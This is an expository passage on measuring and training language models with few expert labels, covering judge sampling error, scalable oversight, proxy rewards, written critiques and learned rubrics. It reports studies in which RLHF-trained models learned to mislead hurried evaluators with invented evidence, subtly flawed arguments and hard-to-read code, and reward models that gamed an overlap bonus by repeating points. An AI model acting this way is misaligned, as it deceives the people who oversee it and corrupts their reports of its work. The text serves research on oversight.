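However, engineers had scored only the 15. A language model, tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average, had labelled the other 39. Some of the apparent failure may therefore be due to labelling errors. Wahi acknowledges this, and notes that using a model to label examples gives it the authority that the paper argues against.

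Luck could also account for some of the gap, because tuning on a small set partly selects for prompts that happen to suit it. A judge whose true agreement rate with the engineers is 51.9% has about a 2.5% chance of matching at least 12 scores out of 15. If a developer tries ten prompts with that same agreement rate and keeps the best, the chance that the best one does this well is about 22%, assuming the attempts are independent.

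Even without any tuning, a small sample gives only a rough measurement. If a judge agrees with people on a share p of n randomly chosen examples, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the measured agreement will be within two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) of the true rate. For a measured agreement of 80%:

| Labels | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
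| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 250 | 2.5 points | 75% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |

With 50 labels, a developer can tell a good judge from a useless one but can't choose between two decent ones. It takes about 530 labels per judge for a difference between 80% and 75% to exceed the sampling error. Fewer are enough if both judges mark the same examples and tend to make the same mistakes. Going from 50 labels to 1,000 takes twenty times the work and reduces the sampling error by a factor of about 4.5.

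So a set large enough for training can be too small for testing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' 1,000 pairs were enough to train a reward model, but a developer who used 950 of them for training would have only 50 left to test it. The formula also assumes that the test examples resemble the answers the judge will score later, which stops being true as the policy changes. Labels collected during training can help with this.

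### Spending a budget of labels

A small set of labels may be more useful if someone chooses carefully what to label. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents make this choice. An agent writes instructions for a smaller model, which uses them to write poems on set topics. A judge scores the poems against a rubric that the agent can't see, and each score uses up one label from a fixed budget. The agent then submits its best instructions, and the judge scores poems that the smaller model writes with them on new topics.

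The researchers compare the result with two reference points, the score with no guidance and the score when the instructions include the hidden rubric:

normalised score = (agent's score − score with no guidance) / (score with the rubric − score with no guidance)

A value of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had read the rubric.

In one run, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a budget of 1,000 labels to learn the taste of a judge whose rubric was based on John Milton's poetry. It began with small batches in different styles. Contemporary free verse averaged 3.0, traditional formal verse 3.4 and high Romantic verse 4.1. It then looked for features shared by the high-scoring poems, added the promising ones to its instructions, and removed some to see whether the score fell. The final instructions scored 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap. It stopped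 after 36 batches and 478 labels.

Scores generally rose with the number of labels available across five judges and several agents, but the agents tended to leave labels unused. Fable 5 was the best agent when few labels were available, but it gained nothing from the largest number of labels, where it scored about the same as the older Opus 4.6.

Each batch in the Milton run had only 8 to 20 poems, and the best batch averaged 6.67, about half a point above the final result. An agent that picks its instructions based on their best batch risks the same mistake as a developer who tunes a judge on 15 directories.

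The experiment is weak evidence that 500 labels are enough to learn an editor's taste, because all the labels came from a language model, Opus 4.6, applying a fixed rubric that awards partial credit for each feature. Each feature changes the score by itself, so an agent can find them one at a time. A human reader, by contrast, may like an archaic word in one poem and dislike it in the next. The experiment also rewards the agent for learning what the judge scores highly, whether or not the poems are good, so an agent that excels at it would be equally good at finding a judge's weaknesses.

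### What hurried evaluators approve

Mistakes that most evaluators make are a separate problem from sampling error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied such mistakes on two tasks with known answers, comparing what people approved with what was correct. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

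The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, then asked people to check answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table gives results for 250 questions per task. A false approval is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted as correct.

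| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a chatbot comparison site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | – | 18.3 points higher |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. On the reading task, the first of these models led evaluators to pick the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws.

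The researchers based the programming reward on how hurried evaluators test code. In a pilot study, people had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on more complex inputs. Its code also became harder to read, which made the remaining errors more difficult to spot.

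Haste explains the reading results less easily, because the judgements behind the first reward came from people with no time limit. The time limits applied to the people who checked the finished models. But the people without a time limit had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, and the policy then produced its own arguments, which were not in the reward model's training data.

Carefully checked labels for just 250 reading questions were enough to show that evaluators' approval of the models' answers had risen without a matching rise in accuracy. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. A developer relying on the evaluators alone, who were limited to three minutes, would have seen only the rise in approval.

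## Repeated written feedback from an expert

Readers with no time limit established which answers were right when readers given three minutes approved wrong ones, but a training run produces too many answers for anyone to study each one that closely. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the oversight problem usually takes this form. An AI takes a great many actions, and a person could assess any one of them after long study, but nobody has time to study them all. He expects this case to matter more than the one people tend to imagine when they discuss supervising powerful AI, in which an action is too subtle for anyone ever to understand. For example, a reviewer who reads enough of a large program can usually tell whether a change to it is sound or adds a security hole. Better oversight then means getting the same quality of judgement with less human time. Shlegeris adds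 that the best strategy may be to use far fewer and far more expensive labels than developers use now.

Ye and Benton test a version of that strategy in which each expert label is a long written critique that ends with a score. A cheap proxy scores the policy's answers during training. When the expert's scores for those answers start to fall, training stops and the expert critiques the policy's latest answers. Ye and Benton use the critiques to correct the proxy, and training continues.

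A stronger language model wrote all the critiques in place of a human expert, which allowed a comparison that would be impossible with people. The researchers also trained policies on the model's own score for every answer, then measured how much of that improvement each other method achieved with less feedback from the model.

### Two settings and a yardstick

In the first setting, Qwen3-8B writes 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 acts as the expert, with instructions to value coherence and technique, dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and accept almost any theme. It critiques each story, then scores it from 0 to 100. Its repeated scores for the same story have a standard deviation of four to five points.

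In the second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a proposal for an AI alignment research project and plans the best first experiment, which one person should be able to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert. On its scale, 0 is a plan by an uninformed outsider, 50 is one by a median alignment researcher and 100 is one by a world-class researcher.

The proxy in each setting is built on the same model as the policy, so it is a much weaker judge than the expert. Researchers call this arrangement sandwiching. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the original design, which uses tasks where human specialists succeed but unaided humans and current AI systems fail. The specialists can then check whether a new method has helped the less capable supervisors. Here Opus is the specialist, and the proxy is the less capable supervisor.

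The yardstick is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score after the method − starting score) / (best score from direct training − starting score)

The expert gave all the scores. Training directly on these scores took on the order of 100,000 labels and raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. If stories started at 30 (an invented figure), direct training would bring them to 69, and a method that reached 50 would recover 20 of those 39 points, or 51%.

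The measure has two weaknesses here. Direct training eventually made the policy's outputs nearly all the same, so the researchers chose by hand when to stop, and the size of the gap depends on that choice. The expert, Opus, also provided both the training labels and the final scores, so a policy that had only learned to match Opus's preferences would count as improved.

A high figure for one model may also fail to carry over to others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same measure in a related problem, where a weak model teaches a strong one. Zero means that the strong model does no better than its teacher. The best gap recovered by two human researchers in a week was 0.23, and AI agents raised this to 0.97. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, it gave no statistically significant improvement.

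### Correcting the proxy

The researchers corrected the proxy in two ways, by rewriting its instructions and by fine-tuning it. With rubrics, the first of these worked as follows for stories:

1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores them.
2. A strong model reads ten of the stories, along with the expert's and the proxy's assessments of each, and writes a rubric to bring the proxy closer to the expert. Repeating this produces 20 rubrics.
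3. The researchers measure how well the proxy agrees with the expert under each rubric, using 800 other stories, and keep the best three.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores under those three rubrics.
5. The expert scores 100 of the policy's new stories. If the scores have dropped significantly, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise the policy trains for another 50 steps.

The researchers checked frequently because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. They also tried few-shot prompts, which show the proxy five of the expert's complete assessments instead of a rubric.

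Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights so that it learns to write the expert's critique, deliberation and score. For stories, the smallest version began with 3,000 expert labels and added 1,500 every 500 steps, while the largest began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. These runs updated the proxy on a fixed schedule, not in response to signs of over-optimisation.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert labels | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert labels |
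|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided proxy | 8% | for checks only | 39% | for checks only |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Few-shot prompt for each topic or proposal | about 35% | about 5,000 | no improvement | – |
| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | – |

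(The savings are relative to direct training on the expert's scores.)

The unaided proxy used the expert's grading instructions but none of its critiques. The results slightly overstate the proxy's performance, because the researchers had the expert evaluate the policy every 50 to 100 steps and used the last checkpoint before the score fell. A developer without those evaluations wouldn't know when to stop training.

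For plans, rubrics did no better than the unaided proxy. The difference between 35% and 39% could easily be chance, since it is less than one point on the expert's scale and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. For stories, rubrics raised the gain from about 3 points to nearly 14. Haiku was a much better judge to begin with than the small Qwen model, and Gunjal and colleagues also found that their weakest judge benefited most from a rubric.

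A single few-shot prompt for all tasks was largely ineffective in both settings. With some of these prompts, the proxy initially agreed closely with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. Giving the proxy two assessed stories on each topic worked better, but required more labels than the rubrics to reach the same 35%.

#### Whether repetition helped

Repeating the feedback added little when the corrections went into a prompt. The story run went through four rounds of rubrics and the plan run through three, but nearly all the improvement came by the end of the first round. In later rounds, the proxy gave almost every story close to full marks even with a new rubric, which left little training signal.

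Fine-tuned proxies benefited much more. In one test, the researchers took the proxies from successive rounds of story training and used each to train a new policy from scratch. The first-round proxy, which was trained only on the untrained policy's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the second- and third-round proxies did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories, and the later proxies were better only on stories written after several hundred steps of training. The later proxies were also trained on more labels in total, but if that were the reason, they should have done better on the early stories too. Their advantage more likely came from the critiques of newer stories.

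### Predicting whether a proxy will help

Step 3 of the rubric method needs a way to compare proxies without training a policy on each one. Ye and Benton derive one from what a small training step does. The policy's expected expert score is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its expert score. Suppose a step changes each probability in proportion to the proxy's advantage:

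change in probability = η × probability × proxy advantage

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying each change by the answer's expert score and adding them up gives the change in the expected expert score:

change in expert score = η × average of (proxy advantage × expert score)

Subtracting the group's mean from the expert scores doesn't change this result, because the proxy's advantages average zero within a group. Dividing the centred scores by their standard deviation then turns them into advantages too. The average product of the two sets of advantages is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Averaging this correlation over many prompts gives the advantage correlation.

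Here is the calculation for one invented group of four stories:

| Story | Proxy score | Expert score | Proxy advantage | Expert advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 1.8 |
| B | 70 | 70 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.2 |
| C | 80 | 60 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.2 |
| D | 90 | 80 | +1.34 | +1.34 | 1.8 |

The products add up to 3.2, so the correlation is 3.2/4 = 0.8. The proxy's scores are too high and put B and C in the wrong order, but they rank the best and worst stories correctly. If the four stories are equally likely at first and η is 0.1, the probability of D rises from 25% to 28.4% and that of A falls to 21.6%. The expected expert score rises from 65 to 65.9, as the formula predicts (0.1 × 0.8 × 11.18, where 11.18 is the standard deviation of the expert scores).

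#### Why a positive value is not enough

In the later rounds of rubric training, the expert's scores sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive, which predicts improvement. This can happen for several reasons.

The average correlation weights all prompts equally, even though the expert may see large differences between answers to one prompt and small differences between answers to another. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for a prompt where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2, and −0.4 for a prompt where the standard deviation is 10. The average correlation is +0.2, but the expected changes in the expert's score are +1.6η and −4η, so the policy gets worse overall.

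The derivation also assumes that training adjusts the probability of each answer separately. A real update changes weights that affect every answer, including ones that nobody sampled. In one story-writing run, the expert's scores dropped sharply around step 700 because the policy had begun writing extremely long answers and switching languages. The predicted change was nearly always positive, even while the expert's scores were falling. The researchers suggest that incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can cause a sudden collapse, whereas improvement is gradual.

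Finally, the correlation describes the policy's current answers, and it declined during training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic control. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, but a policy trained to maximise average speed did worse on the true objective than typical human drivers.

The correlation is still useful for choosing between similar proxies. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies.

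### Where the labels went

The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert labels, mostly to measure proxies rather than to teach them. Writing a rubric took only ten labels, choosing between rubrics took 800, and each check for over-optimisation took another 100. The researchers saved the labels from these checks for reuse.

Choosing a rubric takes many labels because small samples give noisy correlations. If the true correlation is r and the labels are independent, the standard error of the measured correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n. For a correlation of 0.4, that is 0.08 with 100 labels and 0.03 with 800. The rubrics' correlations typically differed by around 0.1, so a choice based on 100 labels would often have been wrong. Ye and Benton estimate that a clean measurement needs around 1,000. The same labels can assess any number of rubrics, though, so trying 20 takes no more expert time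 than trying two.

Fine-tuning uses its labels to train the proxy, but it needs many of them before it helps at all. When fine-tuned on a small number of critiques, the Qwen proxy agreed with the expert less than the unaided proxy did, and it recovered only with more data and several passes over it. The researchers therefore recommend a large first batch of critiques.

#### Choosing which answers to label

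An obvious way to save labels is to show the expert only the most informative answers. The researchers compared three ways of choosing from a pool of about 100:

- at random
- the answers for which the proxy's own repeated scores varied most, relative to their average
- the answers for which the proxy's advantage differed most from the expert's

None of the selection methods produced reliably better proxies. Results from two prompts written from the same answers differed more than the methods' average results did, so chance variation in the writing mattered more than which answers the writer saw. The third method also wouldn't save any expert time, because the expert has to label the whole pool before anyone can find the disagreements.

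Ye and Benton tested selection only for prompts that can hold just five to ten assessments, so their finding doesn't contradict the results at Skywork AI, where a program searched millions of pairs for ones that resembled the reward model's mistakes. A method that trains on thousands of examples can benefit more from a good selection.

### Critiques compared with scores

To see how much the written critiques contributed, Ye and Benton trained another story proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many labels as the largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the agreement soon dropped again. The proxy trained on critiques kept agreeing with the expert for much longer.

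A score doesn't show what was wrong with a story. Suppose the expert gives a story 42 because the last paragraph spells out the moral. A reward model trained only on scores might instead learn to penalise the seaside setting or the short sentences, if other weak stories in the data share them. Its predictions can still be quite accurate until the policy starts to write different stories. A critique that identifies the last paragraph as the problem rules out these other explanations.

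The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the two proxies also differed in how they graded. The one trained on critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately. In the earlier experiment with a gold-standard judge, all the judges learned from the same gold scores, but only the policies trained against judges that scored immediately visibly over-optimised. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning in writing. Testing a proxy that wrote an assessment but learned only from scores would separate the two effects.

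In the opposite comparison, the researchers gave the proxy a story and the expert's critique, but no score, and had it write its own assessment and score. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the proxy was also given the score. An expert who finds it easy to say what is wrong with a story but hard to decide between scoring it 62 or 67 could give only the critique.

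Critiques can also train the policy directly, without a proxy. Earlier work trained models on small amounts of human-written feedback. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* used it for summaries and computer programs, and *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 feedback records. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers, reads a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the policy more likely to give the revision as its first answer, so that it no longer needs the critique.

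Song and colleagues compare each revision's reward with the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed and every revision does, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing the revisions with each other would give them all an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from a critique that always worked. They report better results than ordinary GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. The method still needs a reward for each answer, so for creative writing it can supplement a proxy reward but can't replace it.

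### Critiques written by people

The best evidence on human critiques comes from training models to judge answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies reward models that compare two answers in writing and then choose one. Developers usually reward such a model whenever its choice matches the human label. With only two options, the model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, a model and a human annotator preferred the same explanation of the French Revolution. The model preferred it for its structure and called both explanations factually correct, while the annotator preferred it because the other contained historical errors. Leading models gave flawed critiques for a quarter to a third of their correct choices.

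Wang and colleagues added a bonus for giving reasons that match the human's. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and the reward model's critique, and calculates their overlap as backward inference does, but with points in place of words. If the human critique has two points and the reward model's has three, one shared point gives an overlap of 2/5 = 0.4 and two give 4/5 = 0.8. The reward model gets the bonus if its choice is right and the overlap is above 0.5.

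A test on 49 hand-checked critiques suggests that the annotator's words contain information an LLM judge lacks. GPT-5-mini was right about whether a critique was sound 49% of the time when it judged alone, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those in the human critique.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, all from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the bonus. If this model stayed fixed, its accuracy declined during training because the reward model's critiques kept changing, so the researchers updated it at every step. This loop needs no new human work, because an annotator's critique of two fixed answers can be used to check any number of the reward model's critiques of them, whereas a critique of one of the policy's stories applies only to that story.

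Updating the second model improved average accuracy by less than a point over leaving it fixed, in tests with two reward models. The human critiques had a clearer effect, though a smaller one than the paper reports. The paper reports that the seven-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.8% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven individual results it lists with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. On the three writing benchmarks, the gain averages only 1.1 points. The models trained with and without the bonus both reasoned in writing before they chose, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the score-only proxy.

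The difference was larger when Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model for 100 steps. The policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four LLM judges. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

Rewards for critiques can be hacked too. When the researchers rewarded only the share of the annotator's points that the reward model mentioned, it learned to write too many points. With the overlap formula, it eventually learned to repeat the same point many times. The researchers stopped this by telling the model that calculates the overlap to check for repetition.

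Ordinary reward models that output only a score were still more accurate at this size. One with eight billion parameters averaged 68.7% on the same benchmarks. But accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure over-optimisation, which is how the score-only story proxy failed, so this result doesn't settle which kind is the better reward. It does mean critiques aren't always the better use of an annotator's time.

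### From model labels to expert hours

Suppose that a human expert needs 20 minutes to read a 1,000-word story or plan and write a critique. The label counts then translate as follows, with a working year of 1,800 hours:

| Expert labels | Hours | One person working full time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33,333 | about 18.5 years |
| 5,000 | 1,667 | about 11 months |
| 1,500 (one small update) | 500 | about 3 months |
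| 10 (one rubric) | 3.3 | half a day |

Almost no one could train directly on expert scores, but a company with a few qualified staff could collect 5,000 critiques. Ten experts would still need 50 hours each to write the 1,500 critiques for every small update, so training would have to pause for more than a week each time or continue with the old proxy. The experiments don't show the effect of this delay because a language model provides the critiques almost immediately.

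A brief judgement may take less than 20 minutes. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) paid ten AI safety researchers to assess research proposals written by a language model. The researchers had 90 minutes to score and briefly comment on each batch of 15 proposals, then spent another hour discussing their disagreements in pairs. At six minutes per proposal, 5,000 labels would take 500 hours, excluding the discussions.

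The same study raises doubts about using Opus as the expert on research plans. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Opus 4.5, the expert in the plan experiment, agreed with 54% of the choices, and Haiku 4.5, the model it was supposed to teach, agreed with 56%. The best model, Fable 5, reached 60%. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten points, so the results don't show whether Opus is any better or worse than Haiku, or whether either is better than guessing.

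Opus may be better at judging a plan for a project's first experiment than a proposal for the whole project. It may also notice a large improvement between an untrained policy and a trained one even if it can't rank two similar proposals. But GRPO relies on ranking plans that one model wrote for the same proposal, which is closer to ranking similar proposals. The 18-point gain therefore shows that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus prefers, but it's unclear how much better an experienced researcher would find them.

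Human experts would disagree with each other, a difficulty that a single model avoids. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on only 53% of proposal pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, which a colleague can point out. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. If one of these researchers wrote all the critiques, the proxy would learn that person's expectations and priorities along with their expertise.

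Models also had trouble learning from the researchers' comments. When Baig and colleagues put past scores and comments in the prompt, only some models predicted the researchers' choices better. The models' explanations often relied on simple cues, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like.

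## Learning a rubric from expert prose

Written critiques take hours of an expert's time, but experts have already published a great deal of writing that can serve the same purpose. When a scientist leaves a result out of an introduction, for example, the finished text reflects a decision that the result doesn't belong there. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses such texts as labels. The paper is largely about AI agents that do research, but one part describes a way to train models to write better, called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR). The method assumes that an expert's passage is better than a model's attempt at the same passage, so nobody has to grade them, and searches for a rubric that scores the expert's passage higher.

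### Judges that prefer the replacement

Li and colleagues removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers, then had a model read the rest of each paper and write a replacement. They required the replacement to be about as long as the original, because models without a length limit wrote sections two or three times as long.

The researchers then showed both versions to an LLM judge, in both orders, and asked which was better. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as writers and judges, and the judges picked the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers scored the versions with automatically generated rubrics instead, the model's version scored higher every time.

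Those rubrics came from instructions to list the claims, methods and results that a strong section of this particular paper must convey, so they read like checklists of the paper's contents. A model that has read the whole paper can satisfy such a checklist by restating a little of everything, which produces what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper". The original author's section loses marks for leaving out details that belong in other sections. Rubrics that mostly reward including content had made medical answers longer and worse in much the same way.

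The judges may have been right that the replacements were better. The paper has no independent readers to settle this, but there is evidence from fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent models. On a five-point scale, people gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. An LLM judge gave the human stories 4.90 and every machine story exactly 5. Even without its bias, that judge would be useless as a reward for creativity, because GRPO gets no training signal from 16 stories with the same score. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, and their human writers were amateurs.

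If each model simply liked its own style, developers could use a judge from another company. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tests this by reanalysing an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same items. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Models picked their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences predicted, and the margin of error includes zero. A judge from another company would therefore probably have much the same bias. (The models date from 2023 and 2024, and Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.)

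An LLM judge's bias toward machine-written text may depend on what it is asked to judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong bias toward machine-rewritten documents when an LLM judged their relevance to a search query. Relevance depends mainly on what a document is about, which rewriting changes very little.

### Rewriting the instructions

RL-XAR leaves the judge alone and changes the instructions for writing rubrics:

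1. The researchers split each expert text into a context and the passage to be written.
2. The current policy writes its own version of the passage from the context.
3. A language model reads the context and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria, following a set of instructions. A judge scores both passages from 0 to 10 on each criterion.
4. Another model, the optimiser, sees the instructions, the scores and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the examples where the expert did worst. It rewrites the instructions to raise the expert's score relative to the policy's.
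5. After several revisions, the researchers keep the best instructions and train the policy with GRPO on the rubrics they produce.
6. The process returns to step 2 with the trained policy, and ends when the optimiser can no longer find a gap.

The gap is the expert's weighted score minus the model's. Here is an invented example for a related-work section, the part of a paper that discusses earlier research:

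| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Explains the paper's own method in detail | 0.4 | 2 | 9 |
| Initial | Covers the datasets and results | 0.3 | 1 | 8 |
| Initial | Is clear and precise | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| | **Weighted score** | | **3.2** | **8.4** |
| Revised | Keeps to the job of a related-work section | 0.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Revised | Selects the earlier work that matters | 0.3 | 7 | 4 |
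| Revised | Has no padding | 0.3 | 7 | 4 |
| | **Weighted score** | | **7.4** | **3.2** |

The two passages are the same throughout, but the gap moves from −5.2 to +4.2.

In a first trial, the researchers revised the instructions seven times using 32 sections from eight papers, and checked them on 20 sections from five others. On the held-out papers, the gap between the experts' average score and the model's started at −4.2, became positive at the fourth revision and peaked at +2.76 at the fifth. Over the trial, the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of the change in the gap came from the model's lower scores.

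The best instructions give the most weight to staying within the section's purpose. They call omission "a virtue" and cap a criterion's score at 5 if the section includes even one detail that belongs in another section. A related-work section that mentions the paper's own method fails badly.

Tkachenko and colleagues had also chosen rubrics by the size of a gap, but between a stronger and a weaker model. Replacing the stronger model with a human expert means the rubric can penalise habits that all models share. RL-XAR's pairs also resemble those Fan and colleagues cut from web pages, except that RL-XAR uses only writing chosen for its quality and compares it with a serious attempt at the same passage.

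### A contest between writer and grader

Li and colleagues note that their approach resembles generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. For example, a generator produces pictures of faces, and a discriminator learns to tell them from photographs. The generator learns to fool the discriminator, which then learns from the improved pictures. Ideally, training ends when the discriminator can only guess which pictures are real. In RL-XAR, the policy is the generator, and the rubric and judge together act as the discriminator.

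The main difference between a rubric and an ordinary discriminator is that the rubric's criteria are written in English, so a person can read them and reject a bad one before training starts. An ordinary discriminator can use any feature that separates the two groups of text, and nobody can easily tell which feature it is using.

Others have applied the adversarial idea to language models more directly. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to distinguish expert answers from the policy's, while the policy learns to write answers that pass as expert. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator trained on human examples with a verifiable reward. It reports closer stylistic matches, more varied outputs and less reward hacking, but also somewhat unstable training, because the policy and discriminator kept changing. The features available to the discriminator strongly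 influenced what the policy learned to copy.

RL-XAR mostly avoids the instability by keeping the rubrics fixed while the policy trains. In a brief experiment with stories, training the rubric writer and the policy at the same time raised the policy's score from 2.8 to 6.0, compared with 8.2 with fixed rubrics.

### Papers, stories and Wikipedia articles

In the main experiments, the policy was Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and a much larger Qwen model gave the rewards. GPT-5.6 judged the final tests. The scores in this table are scaled so that the expert text gets 10:

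| Task | Training examples | Largest validation gap | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 2,244 | +2.76 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
| Story continuations | 2,290 | +2.77 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Wikipedia sections | 1,187 | +1.07 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

(The gaps come from choosing the first rubrics, with a different model as the writer.)

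#### Three sets of rubrics for papers

The sections came from 561 papers. The researchers produced three successive sets of rubrics, each designed to expose the policy's faults at that point. They trained on the first two and kept the third for testing. A writer's overall score is the lowest of its scores on the three sets.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
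| Expert | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round looks like over-optimisation. The policy overtook the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, did much worse on the second set and made no progress on the third. The second round corrected this, which is good evidence that the rubrics need updating as the policy changes.

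The third set gives the fairest estimate of the total gain, 1.2 points, because the policy never trained on it. On that set, the policy is level with Claude 5.5 Opus. The policy leads in the overall ranking only because Claude's lowest score is on the first set, which the policy had trained on and Claude had not. The experts were still slightly ahead on the third set when the process stopped.

#### Stories

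For stories, the policy read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300. The training books were out of copyright. To choose and test the rubrics, the researchers used novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer Prize winners. They preferred less popular titles and dropped passages that a model could recite from memory.

The novelists scored slightly higher than the model even under the initial rubrics, by 0.16, so fiction didn't show the failure that prompted the method. The revisions widened this lead.

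The gain from 2.8 to 8.2 is the largest of the three, but it is less reliable than the result for papers because there was only one round of training and the test used the same kind of rubric as the training. After one round on papers, a test of that sort would have shown a rise from 8.1 to 11.0, even though the third rubrics showed no improvement.

Simple measurements also showed a change that the rubric missed. The novelists' sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's 13, but the trained policy's averaged 27. It also wrote half as many paragraphs as the novelists. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a score for 12 countable features, such as sentence length and the number of semicolons. Each feature earned full marks if it was within one standard deviation of the original passage's value, and fewer marks beyond that. Average sentence length fell to 20 words, while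 the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

#### Wikipedia

The Wikipedia articles had all passed a review by the site's editors. The policy received only the title and a section heading, and training barely improved it.

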